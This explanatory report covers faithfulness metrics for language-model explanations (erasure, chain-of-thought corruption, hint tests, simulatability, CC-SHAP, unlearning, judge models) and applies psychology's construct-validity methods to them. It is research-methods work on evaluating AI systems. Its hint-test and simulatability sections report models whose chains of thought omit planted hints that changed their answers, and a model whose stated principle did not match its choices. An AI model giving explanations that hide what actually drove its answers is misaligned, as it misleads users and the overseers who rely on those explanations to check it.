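# Construct validity methods for testing whether model explanations reflect model reasoning

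## What faithfulness means and how it is scored

Many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Others explain an answer afterwards, when asked. These explanations could help a doctor check a diagnosis or a developer catch a model that behaves badly, provided they reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and they have proposed many faithfulness metrics, which are procedures for scoring or labeling how faithful an explanation is.

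Nobody can compare an explanation directly with the model's real reasoning, so faithfulness metrics need checking too. Psychologists have worked on the same problem since the 1950s. For example, they need evidence that a score on an anxiety questionnaire reflects anxiety and not, say, a habit of choosing high ratings. They call a property that they can only infer from measurements a construct, and the evidence that a measure captures it construct validity. Such evidence is still limited for faithfulness metrics. In 2025, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes this remark as its starting point.

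### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definition that most later work uses. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a developer could train a text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to an existing classifier. The generator's output would read well but might have no connection to what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and assumes it gives the model's actual reasons.

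An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, although none of the highlights reflect how the model decided.

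They draw two rules from this. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Evaluators should also not rely on human-provided correct answers, because explanations of wrong answers should be as faithful as explanations of right ones. They also want faithfulness scored by degree rather than as yes or no, because every explanation simplifies and loses information, so a determined critic can always find some input where it fails.

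Other papers define faithfulness differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require a faithful chain to be sound reasoning as well as an accurate reflection of the decision process. A model that makes a mistake and reports it accurately is therefore unfaithful by their definition, though faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning, covers whether each step is valid but not the model's internal computation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, by Chen, Subhash and colleagues, collects competing formulas, some of which measure how closely an explanation approximates the model's outputs and others whether it omits anything important. Some disagreement between metrics therefore comes from differing definitions. The rest of this report uses Jacovi and Goldberg's.

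### The missing answer key

Researchers have no ground truth against which to score faithfulness. They can read every number inside an open model, but they cannot translate billions of interacting numbers into a list of reasons to compare with the explanation. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), whose experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* supplied four widely used metrics, concede that they had no separate view of the model's real reasoning, so they could not decide how much weight each experiment deserved. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes the same point about the whole field, describing the existing metrics as proxies because there is no ground truth.

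A metric can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale gives consistent readings, and taller people tend to get higher ones, but it is still a bad way to measure height. Careful human labels can have a similar problem. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 chains of thought, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts mark each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discuss their disagreements, and discard the cases they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they match the model's computation, which neither expert could see.

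Every faithfulness metric has to assume something about how a model's reasoning relates to its observable behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests then in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that the parts of an input contribute to the answer independently of one another. None of these assumptions is safe. For example, two models could make the same predictions through different reasoning, just as two pupils can both get 12 on an arithmetic problem, one by adding and the other by multiplying.

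### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attributions give each part of the input a weight. If a classifier labels a film review negative, the attribution might put most of the weight on the words "dull" and "lifeless".

Concept-based explanations describe a prediction in terms of ideas a reader would recognize, regardless of how the text words them. For example, an explanation of a heart disease prediction might state that the patient's age mattered a lot and their sex hardly at all.

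Natural-language explanations are free text and include chains of thought. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model's chain of thought multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%.

An attribution contains a narrow claim that an experimenter can test by deleting words. A chain of thought is harder to test because it contains many claims and omits others, and most current metrics are attempts to address this problem.

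### Removing the marked features

Suppose an explanation marks certain words as the grounds for a classification. Delete them, and the model should become less sure. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers that give reasons, turned this idea into two formulas. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the input $x$, and let $r$ be the marked words:

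$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the marked words are removed, and a large drop supports the explanation. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words are kept, so a small drop is better. If the classifier is 95% sure that the review is negative, 40% sure once "dull" and "lifeless" are removed, and 90% sure given only those two words, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05.

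The benchmark also shows that faithfulness and plausibility scores can disagree. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which reflect how strongly the network draws on each word, with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior on altered inputs. Attention weights better matched the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, the faithfulness measure, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for words ranked at random.

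The linking assumption is that deleting the words that drove the answer will lower the model's confidence in it. This fails if a review makes the same complaint twice, because the remaining words can support the same answer. Confidence can also drop just because the deletions made the text hard to interpret, even if the deleted words did not drive the answer.

### Corrupting the chain of thought

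The same idea applies to chains of thought. Lanham and colleagues collected chains from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, altered them in four ways, and had the model answer again.

The early answering test cuts the chain of thought off after each sentence and measures how often the model already gives its final answer. If it does so from the start, the model probably decided before writing the rest of the chain. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions.

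In the test that adds mistakes, another model rewrites one sentence of the chain to include an error, and the original model continues from there. In the Huhulian example, the error changed 24% to 20%, and the rest of the chain arrived at 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of its earlier 7.2%. If the answer changes because of the error, this shows that the model was using its chain.

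The paraphrasing test rewords the opening sentences of the chain of thought to check whether the choice of words hides information. The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with dots to check whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Lanham and colleagues measured accuracy in both tests. Rewording left it almost unchanged, and the dots brought no improvement over having no chain.

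Later researchers kept the filler procedure and changed what they count. *CASE* (2026), a method for training models toward more faithful chains, uses the share of $M$ questions on which the dots change the answer:

$$FT = \frac{\#\{\, i : a_i^{\text{dots}} \neq a_i^{\text{chain}} \,\}}{M}$$

The numerator counts the questions $i$ on which $a_i^{\text{chain}}$, the answer with the chain, differs from $a_i^{\text{dots}}$, the answer with dots in its place. A high score now counts as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, also measure how far the model's score for its original answer falls, which gives a graded result for a single chain. They reverse the scale for paraphrase, where a changed answer suggests the chain is unfaithful.

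These tests measure how much an answer relies on the chain, which is at most one part of faithfulness. Using them to score faithfulness assumes that if an answer depends on the chain, the model reached it in the way the chain describes. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the decision can still be faithful, and that reasoning that influences the decision can be unfaithful. For example, a strong model that knows the answer to an easy question at once, and then correctly gives its reasons, scores low on the early-answering and filler-token tests.

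### The hint test

The hint test starts from a reason that the experimenter has planted. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Then it gets the question again with a hint toward a different option, for instance that a Stanford professor favors it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably made the difference, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the rule as follows, for cases where the model switched:

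$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the chain } \mathbf{c}_h \text{ mentions the hint } \mathbf{h} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Usually another language model labels whether the hint appears in the chain of thought. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, this model's labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time.

In the best-known result, from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of that year and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that chains of thought are often rationalizations after the fact.

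The hint test comes closer to having an answer key than the other metrics do, because the experimenter knows one real cause of the answer. It assumes that a faithful chain must name that cause. Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain can omit something and still be accurate in what it includes, and they would call such a chain incomplete. To separate incomplete chains from unfaithful ones, they sampled many chains for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one mentions the hint. With the professor hint, that chance came close to 90% at 16 attempts for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 50% for the other two. More attempts hardly raised it when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

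That is decent evidence that some omissions are a matter of selection. It is a weaker defense of any particular chain, because a user normally reads only one, and if that chain omits what swayed the answer, the user will misunderstand why the model chose it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a different concern in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, which is that a model might not recognize the hint as a hint, in which case it could hardly be expected to report it.

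### Simulatability

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, a reader should be able to predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this simulatability. In the version of Mayne and colleagues, a model answers a question and explains itself. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

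$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{\text{with}} - Acc_{\text{without}}}{1 - Acc_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the normalized simulatability gain is 0.1 divided by 0.3, or about 0.33. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictor less accurate.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, Mayne and colleagues found gains between 11% and 37%. In one failure the method caught, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve into the men when the sexes were reversed.

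This approach assumes that explanations help prediction because they describe the model's reasoning. An explanation could also help by stating general facts about the topic that any informed reader might supply. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues had other models explain the same answers. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the outside explainer was a stronger model, so at least part of the gain comes from something the model has that an observer lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a more modest claim from the same kind of experiment, treating simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is.

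The result depends heavily on how similar the related questions are to the original. Almost any predictor succeeds when they are too similar, but when they are too different, the predictor needs to know what the model believes about the world, which the explanation cannot supply.

### Attributions and unlearning

CC-SHAP, the metric of Parcalabescu and Frank, compares what the model drew on for its answer with what it drew on for its explanation. It builds on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who contributed to it. The players here are the words of the prompt. The procedure hides different subsets of words, records how the model's output probability shifts, and averages each word's contribution. Dividing by the total of the absolute contributions turns these into ratios:

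$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of word $j$. For an output of several words, the ratios are averages over all of them. This gives one profile of the prompt for the answer, $C(P)$, and another for the explanation, $C(E)$. The score is one minus the cosine distance between the two profiles:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = 1 - DIV(C(P)\,\|\,C(E))$$

CC-SHAP runs from −1 to 1, with high values for similar profiles. It assumes that a model which explains itself faithfully draws on the same parts of the prompt when answering and when explaining. Parcalabescu and Frank treat this as a necessary but not sufficient condition, since a model could use the same words in different ways. They say that CC-SHAP, like every earlier test they examined, measures self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, which they can do even when the explanation is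 false.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, go into the weights. Their complaint about corrupted chains is that deleting a sentence from the page does not delete it from the model, which may simply fill the gap from memory. So they take one step of the chain, train the model briefly to make that step less likely, and put the question again, this time with no chain at all. They repeat this for each step, always starting from the original model. The hard version of the score is 1 if unlearning any single step changes the answer. The soft version gives each step $i$ a value according to the probability that the original answer $y$ loses:

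$$\mathrm{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid \mathcal{M}) - p(y \mid \mathcal{M}^{(i)*})$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{(i)*}$ is the model after unlearning step $i$.

This assumes that the training removed the content of that step and little else. To check, the researchers measured how much less likely the step had become and whether answers to 20 unrelated questions stayed the same, which they nearly always did. They regard the score as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the answer can survive even when the explanation was faithful, if the unlearning missed its target or the model had a second valid route to the same conclusion. A newer objection is that the score can also be too high. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also shifts the scores substantially. If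 so, part of the measured faithfulness is a side effect of the training, and the score is not a safe lower bound.

### Judge models

The easiest approach is to give a strong language model the question, the reasoning chain and the answer, and have it judge whether the chain is faithful. The model follows instructions in a prompt and outputs a label, without using a formula. Shen and colleagues treat such judge models as one of three main families of detection method.

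A judge model sees the same text as a human reader, so the method works only if unfaithfulness is visible in that text. Shen and colleagues defend this assumption for their human annotators and list eight visible signs, most commonly skipped steps. Some unfaithful chains surely do show these signs, but a smooth chain that hides the real cause shows none of them, and a faithful account of clumsy reasoning may show several. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human raters assess plausibility rather than faithfulness applies almost unchanged to judge models. In the hint test, a judge only has to decide whether a chain mentions a hint, which is a much easier task and one that people can check.

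### One question, three verdicts

An invented example makes the differences concrete. A model has to choose the best material for the handle of a cooking pot: copper, wood or steel. It answers wood. The experimenter adds that a professor favors steel, and the model switches to steel with this chain of thought:

1. The handle has to carry the weight of a full pot.
2. It also has to last through years of heat.
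3. Wood can char when it is close to a flame.
4. Steel is strong and does not burn, so steel is best.

For simulatability, suppose that the predictor gets four related questions about other handles, each with the professor's remark left in, and that it is right on two without the chain and on three with it. (Real studies average over thousands of questions.)

| Metric | What the experimenter does | What happens | Score |
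|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Looks for the professor in the chain | The chain does not mention the professor | 0, unfaithful |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the four steps with dots | The model goes back to wood | 1, faithful |
| Simulatability | Shows the chain to a predictor | Two of four right becomes three of four | 0.5, partly faithful |

The professor's remark changed the answer, but the chain of thought doesn't mention it. The model also needed the four steps to get to steel, perhaps because the remark affected the answer by changing what the model wrote. The steps also gave the predictor some information about how the model would choose in other cases. Each score correctly measures a different property, and it is still an open question which property should be called faithfulness.

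Small choices in the test also affect the score. If the four related questions leave out the professor, the model may go back to answering "wood" for most of them. A predictor who believed the chain would then do worse than one who had never seen it, so the same explanation would score below zero. Unlearning would give no score, because it applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain.

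Metrics also disagree about real chains of thought. Zaman and Srivastava found that in some models, more than half of the chains that fail the hint test pass another metric. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) got different faithfulness rates from the same data by changing only the classifier used to detect the hint.

Studies that compare metrics on many explanations mostly report two statistics. One is correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from 1 for a perfect positive linear relation, through 0 for no linear relation, to −1 for a perfect negative one. If chains that do well on early answering also tend to do well on CC-SHAP, the two metrics correlate positively, whatever the reason.

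AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a metric ranks a random faithful explanation above a random unfaithful one. Calculating it requires explanations already labeled as faithful or unfaithful. A perfect metric scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Most faithfulness metrics have scored roughly 0.5 when experimenters knew the true reasoning.

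## Convergent validity, discriminant validity and the multitrait-multimethod matrix

In the early 1950s, psychologists also had no direct way to check many of their tests. An employer who tests applicants with blocks can later compare their scores with how well they work, but no later event settles how anxious or creative a person is. A committee of the American Psychological Association was trying to specify what researchers should find out about a test before anyone published it, and two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, wrote the paper that set out how to evaluate tests of traits like these.

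### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from the set of laws in which it appears, which they called a nomological network. For example, a theory of anxiety might hold that anxious people sweat more under threat, think less clearly under stress and strike their friends as tense. These statements jointly give the word "anxiety" its meaning, and researchers can use them to predict which correlations a good anxiety test should show. Some of the laws must involve something observable, because otherwise no evidence could count against the theory.

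Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students mind failing more. In further studies, the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible, although a test of ambition ought to correlate with all of them. Cronbach and Meehl conclude from these low correlations that it is fairly safe to reject the ambition hypothesis.

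A nomological network for faithfulness could start from three predictions. Faithful explanations should help a reader predict the model's other answers. If an experimenter changes how a model reaches its answer, a faithful explanation should change as well. Improving an explanation's prose without changing its content should not make it more faithful. Researchers can check whether a metric's scores fit these predictions without reading the model's reasoning directly. This network is incomplete, though, and Cronbach and Meehl accept that a construct's meaning stays vague while its network has gaps.

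People also have to agree on the network before they can agree on what the evidence shows. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, while another includes repressed hostility. Findings that convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Competing definitions of faithfulness create the same problem, so evidence that convinces Barez and colleagues may not convince Jacovi and Goldberg.

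When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. If early-answering scores were unrelated to simulatability, for instance, either metric could be a poor measure of faithfulness, faithful explanations might not help readers predict the model's behavior, or the follow-up questions could have been badly chosen. A single failure doesn't show which of these is responsible. Cronbach and Meehl therefore put more weight on many successful predictions about very different things than on a few about similar things, because a rival explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

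Researchers can start with an imperfect measure. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to accept the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with those judgments, but it was also more consistent and revealed regularities that touch could not, such as stable melting points. Eventually physicists trusted the thermometer over touch. Hint tests and careful human labels could likewise be rough starting points for measuring faithfulness, which better measures later replace. But the thermometer replaced touch because it fitted into a growing body of physics, not just because it agreed with touch.

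### Agreement and its limits

Cronbach and Meehl left open how to organize all these correlations. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a format and rules for reading it. The paper began with the familiar idea of convergent validity, that independent measures of the same thing should agree. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures are more different. Campbell and Fiske therefore placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible.

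In FaithCoT-Bench, two experts read the same chains of thought and discuss their labels, so their agreement lies near the reliability end of this scale. Agreement between a judge model's labels and the results of editing the tested model's internal activity would lie much nearer the validity end.

Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. Anyone who proposes a new construct is claiming that it differs from existing ones, and that claim needs testing too. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. On the whole, they correlated at least as strongly with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so the evidence gave no reason to treat social intelligence as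 a separate ability.

Tests of different traits can also correlate because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a trait-method unit, a combination of a trait and the method used to measure it, both of which contribute to variation in the scores. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. It is more plausible that raters gave high marks on everything to teachers they liked than that intelligence and voice quality are so closely related.

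Cronbach and Meehl describe a measurement problem similar to one in simulatability. Psychologists had measured "empathy" by asking a judge to predict how another person would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis found that these scores depended on several traits of the judge that affect how the judge sees anyone, so the scores were not evidence that the judge had understood that particular person. Simulatability scores also depend on the predictor, and a weak predictor could make a good explanation look useless. Mayne and colleagues remove part of this problem by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, but predictors may still differ in how well they use an explanation.

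### The matrix and its four criteria

To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher needs at least two traits and at least two methods. Each trait is measured by each method, and the multitrait-multimethod matrix holds all the correlations among the resulting scores. It has four kinds of cell:

| Trait | Method | Campbell and Fiske's term | What the correlation reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
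| Same | Same | Reliability diagonal | Consistency of one measure |
| Same | Different | Validity diagonal | Agreement about one trait across methods |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | A real link between the traits, plus the shared method |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | A baseline, with neither trait nor method in common |

Campbell and Fiske then give four criteria:

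1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of these correlations should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever methods the researcher uses.

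Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed the second criterion, though it may seem too obvious to mention, and usually failed the third. In most of the matrices they assembled from earlier studies, method accounted for more variation than trait did.

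They also explain that psychologists had missed the problem because studies usually reported only a fragment of the matrix, such as two measures of one trait or several traits measured in one way. A correlation of 0.35 between two anxiety tests can seem respectable when the study doesn't also report that one of them correlates at 0.60 with a test of something else.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a text-corruption metric measures faithfulness or just detects models that change their answers after almost any edit. Such a model would score high even if its chains of thought had nothing to do with its reasoning. The researcher therefore measures two traits, faithfulness and general sensitivity to edits.

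One method is text corruption. To measure faithfulness, the researcher inserts an error into a reasoning step and records how much less likely the original answer becomes. To measure general sensitivity, the researcher instead inserts the error into a sentence irrelevant to the question.

The other method is attention masking, which leaves chosen words in the text but stops the model from using them directly. The researcher masks a reasoning step to score faithfulness and masks an irrelevant sentence to score general sensitivity.

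With 500 chains of thought, each scored in all four ways, the matrix might look like this. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and the correlations for the same trait measured by different methods are in bold.

| | Faithfulness, corruption | Sensitivity, corruption | Faithfulness, masking | Sensitivity, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness, corruption** | (0.80) | | | |
| **Sensitivity, corruption** | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
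| **Faithfulness, masking** | **0.35** | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| **Sensitivity, masking** | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.55 | (0.75) |

The two faithfulness scores correlate at 0.35, and the two sensitivity scores correlate at 0.40. With 500 chains, the 95% confidence interval for the faithfulness correlation is about 0.27 to 0.42, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The metric passes the first criterion, though a correlation of 0.35 is modest.

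It also passes the second, because 0.35 and 0.40 are both higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method (0.20 and 0.15). This means that at least some of what the two faithfulness scores have in common is not shared by every other score in the study.

The metric fails the third criterion. The text-corruption score for faithfulness correlates at 0.60 with the text-corruption score for general sensitivity, but only at 0.35 with the masking score for faithfulness. The masking score for faithfulness has the same problem, since it correlates at 0.55 with the masking score for general sensitivity. The model's response to corruption of irrelevant text therefore predicts a chain's text-corruption score for faithfulness better than the chain's masking score for faithfulness does.

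Most of the 0.60 correlation probably comes from the shared method. Faithfulness and general sensitivity may also be related, which would raise the correlation too, but a real relationship should remain when the researcher measures the two traits by different methods, and those correlations are only 0.20 and 0.15.

The fourth criterion needs at least three traits. With two, each triangle of the matrix contains only one correlation, between faithfulness and sensitivity, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding plausibility as a third trait would give each triangle three correlations. The metric would pass if the faithfulness-sensitivity correlation was the highest and the sensitivity-plausibility correlation was the lowest under corruption, under masking and across the two methods. If the order changed with the method, the apparent relations between the traits would depend on how the researcher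 measured them.

Campbell and Fiske advise including traits that theory suggests are independent, because high correlations between them are then easier to interpret. They also warn that discriminant validity can never be fully established. The researcher here could show at most that the metric differs from these measures of general sensitivity. The metric might still measure chain length or question difficulty.

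What counts as a trait also depends on the purpose of the measurement. A habit of choosing high ratings is a nuisance in an anxiety questionnaire, but a psychologist who studies that habit would treat it as the trait. Likewise, an engineer who wants robust models might care about general sensitivity to edits for its own sake, and this sensitivity is a problem only when someone reports it as faithfulness.

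### Reliability

A low correlation between two metrics does not always mean that they measure different things, because noise can also lower the correlation. For example, a text-corruption metric that inserts a random error into a random sentence can give quite different scores on two runs over the same chain.

Charles Spearman, a psychologist, worked out the size of this effect in 1904. Write each observed score as a consistent part plus random error, so that $X = T_X + E_X$ and $Y = T_Y + E_Y$. Assume that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the consistent parts. The errors then add to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance. The reliability of $X$ is the share of its variance that is consistent:

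$$r_{XX} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If $\rho$ is the correlation between the consistent parts, the correlation that the researcher observes is

$$r_{XY} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}$$

Suppose the consistent parts of two metrics correlate at 0.70, and the metrics' reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.45. The square root of 0.80 × 0.45 is 0.60, so the observed correlation is only 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Even if the consistent parts were identical, the observed correlation could not exceed 0.60. Correlations between metrics are therefore hard to interpret when their reliabilities aren't reported.

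Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the correlation without noise. In the invented matrix, the correlation between the two faithfulness scores rises from 0.35 to 0.47, and the correlation between faithfulness and sensitivity under text corruption rises from 0.60 to 0.73. The second is still higher, so noise does not explain why the metric failed the third criterion. Campbell and Fiske warn that an unreliable second measure can make the first look dominated by its method. That would apply here only if masking were much noisier. The reliability of its faithfulness score would have to be about 0.29, rather than 0.70, for the two corrected correlations to be equal.

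The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a researcher computes both scores from the same randomly sampled model answers, an unusual sample can shift both in the same direction, which raises the observed correlation. Correcting it upward then makes the estimate worse. This problem is most likely when the measures share a method.

A narrow sample also lowers correlations. If nearly all the chains in a study are unfaithful, faithfulness varies little, so even good metrics will correlate less strongly. Campbell and Fiske considered it especially hazardous when a sample is narrower on one trait than on another, because this changes some cells of the matrix more than others.

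High reliability does not make a measure valid. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, gives the example of using hair length to measure intelligence. Researchers could measure hair length precisely and replicate the difference between men and women every time, but they would learn nothing about intelligence. In the formula above, $T_X$ is whatever the metric measures consistently, which might be faithfulness, general sensitivity to edits, or explanation length.

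### How valid, rather than whether

Researchers can use Campbell and Fiske's criteria to check whether a measure passes certain comparisons. Cronbach and Meehl wanted to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct, though they thought researchers could usually only put bounds on that amount.

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so squared correlations can bound how much of a test's variance reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test and define creativity as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If it correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36%. That share then lies between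 36% and 84%.

By the same reasoning, if faithfulness is independent of general sensitivity, the 0.60 correlation in the invented matrix means that at least 36% of the variation in text-corruption scores is unrelated to faithfulness. The 0.35 correlation with the other faithfulness measure suggests that about 12% reflects faithfulness, if the two measures share nothing else. Ignoring noise, the share that reflects faithfulness could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 64%, which is too wide a range to justify either recommending or dismissing the metric.

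Schimmack argues that researchers need at least three independent methods to do better. A correlation of 0.40 between two metrics could mean that faithfulness accounts for 40% of the variance in each. It could equally mean that it accounts for 80% in one and 20% in the other, because the square root of 0.80 times 0.20 is also 0.40. Suppose that a third metric correlates at 0.60 with the first and 0.30 with the second. If faithfulness is the only thing the three have in common, the share for the first metric is

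$$\frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{0.30} = 0.80$$

The condition is hard to meet because any other property that two of the metrics share will distort the result, and three perturbation metrics would almost certainly share one.

Schimmack cites limited evidence from psychology suggesting that valid variance makes up about 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales. He also points out that a correlation between measures of different traits can look low enough to show that the traits are distinct when it isn't. In one data set, mothers, fathers and teachers rated whether children listen and whether they are organized. Ratings of different traits by different people had an average correlation of about 0.40, which is far below 1, but the average for ratings of the same trait by different people was only about 0.42. A statistical model of the data estimated the correlation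 between the two underlying traits at 0.99. Correlations between measures of different traits should be well below the correlation between different methods of measuring the same trait, not just well below 1.

### Correlation and cause

These methods rely on correlations, which some psychologists consider a mistake. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, propose a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. Its readings correlate with those of other instruments as a result, but the correlations don't make it valid.

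On this view, researchers who collect correlations can miss the main question. Schimmack notes that cities with more churches also have more murders, because both rise with population. Counts of churches and murders therefore converge, even though they are very different measures. Their correlation suggests a common cause but does not identify it. Several faithfulness metrics might likewise agree because they all respond to question difficulty, even if none of them measures faithfulness.

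The requirement that the attribute exist is also a serious one for faithfulness. If the hint test, the filler-token test and simulatability measure three separate properties, no single attribute called faithfulness could cause the scores of all three. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that two methods of measuring a trait may fail to agree because the trait is not a single thing.

Borsboom and colleagues are right that no pattern of correlations can prove that faithfulness causes a metric's scores, but correlations can be strong evidence against an account of what the metric measures. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the negligible correlations with social class and career aims gave good reason to reject the theory that the test measured ambition. If faithfulness were the main cause of the scores from both methods in the invented matrix, the two faithfulness scores should correlate more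 strongly with each other than either does with general sensitivity. They do not, which is evidence against that account, even though the correct one remains unknown.

The two positions also overlap. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect, which Schimmack reads as a causal claim. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended testing whether an intervention changes scores, such as telling people to make a good impression on a personality test. Such experiments come closest to what Borsboom and colleagues ask for. They are easier to run on language models than on people, because an experimenter can copy a model, change one copy and ask both the same question.

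A causal definition may not remove the need to ask what a metric is for, either. *Valid for What?*, a philosophical paper, doubts that any causal account can establish "unconditional validity", or validity in every research context. A metric might track faithfulness well in short arithmetic problems, where each step depends on the one before, but poorly in long legal arguments. Evidence that it works for arithmetic would not justify using it for legal arguments.

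### The same ideas in AI evaluation

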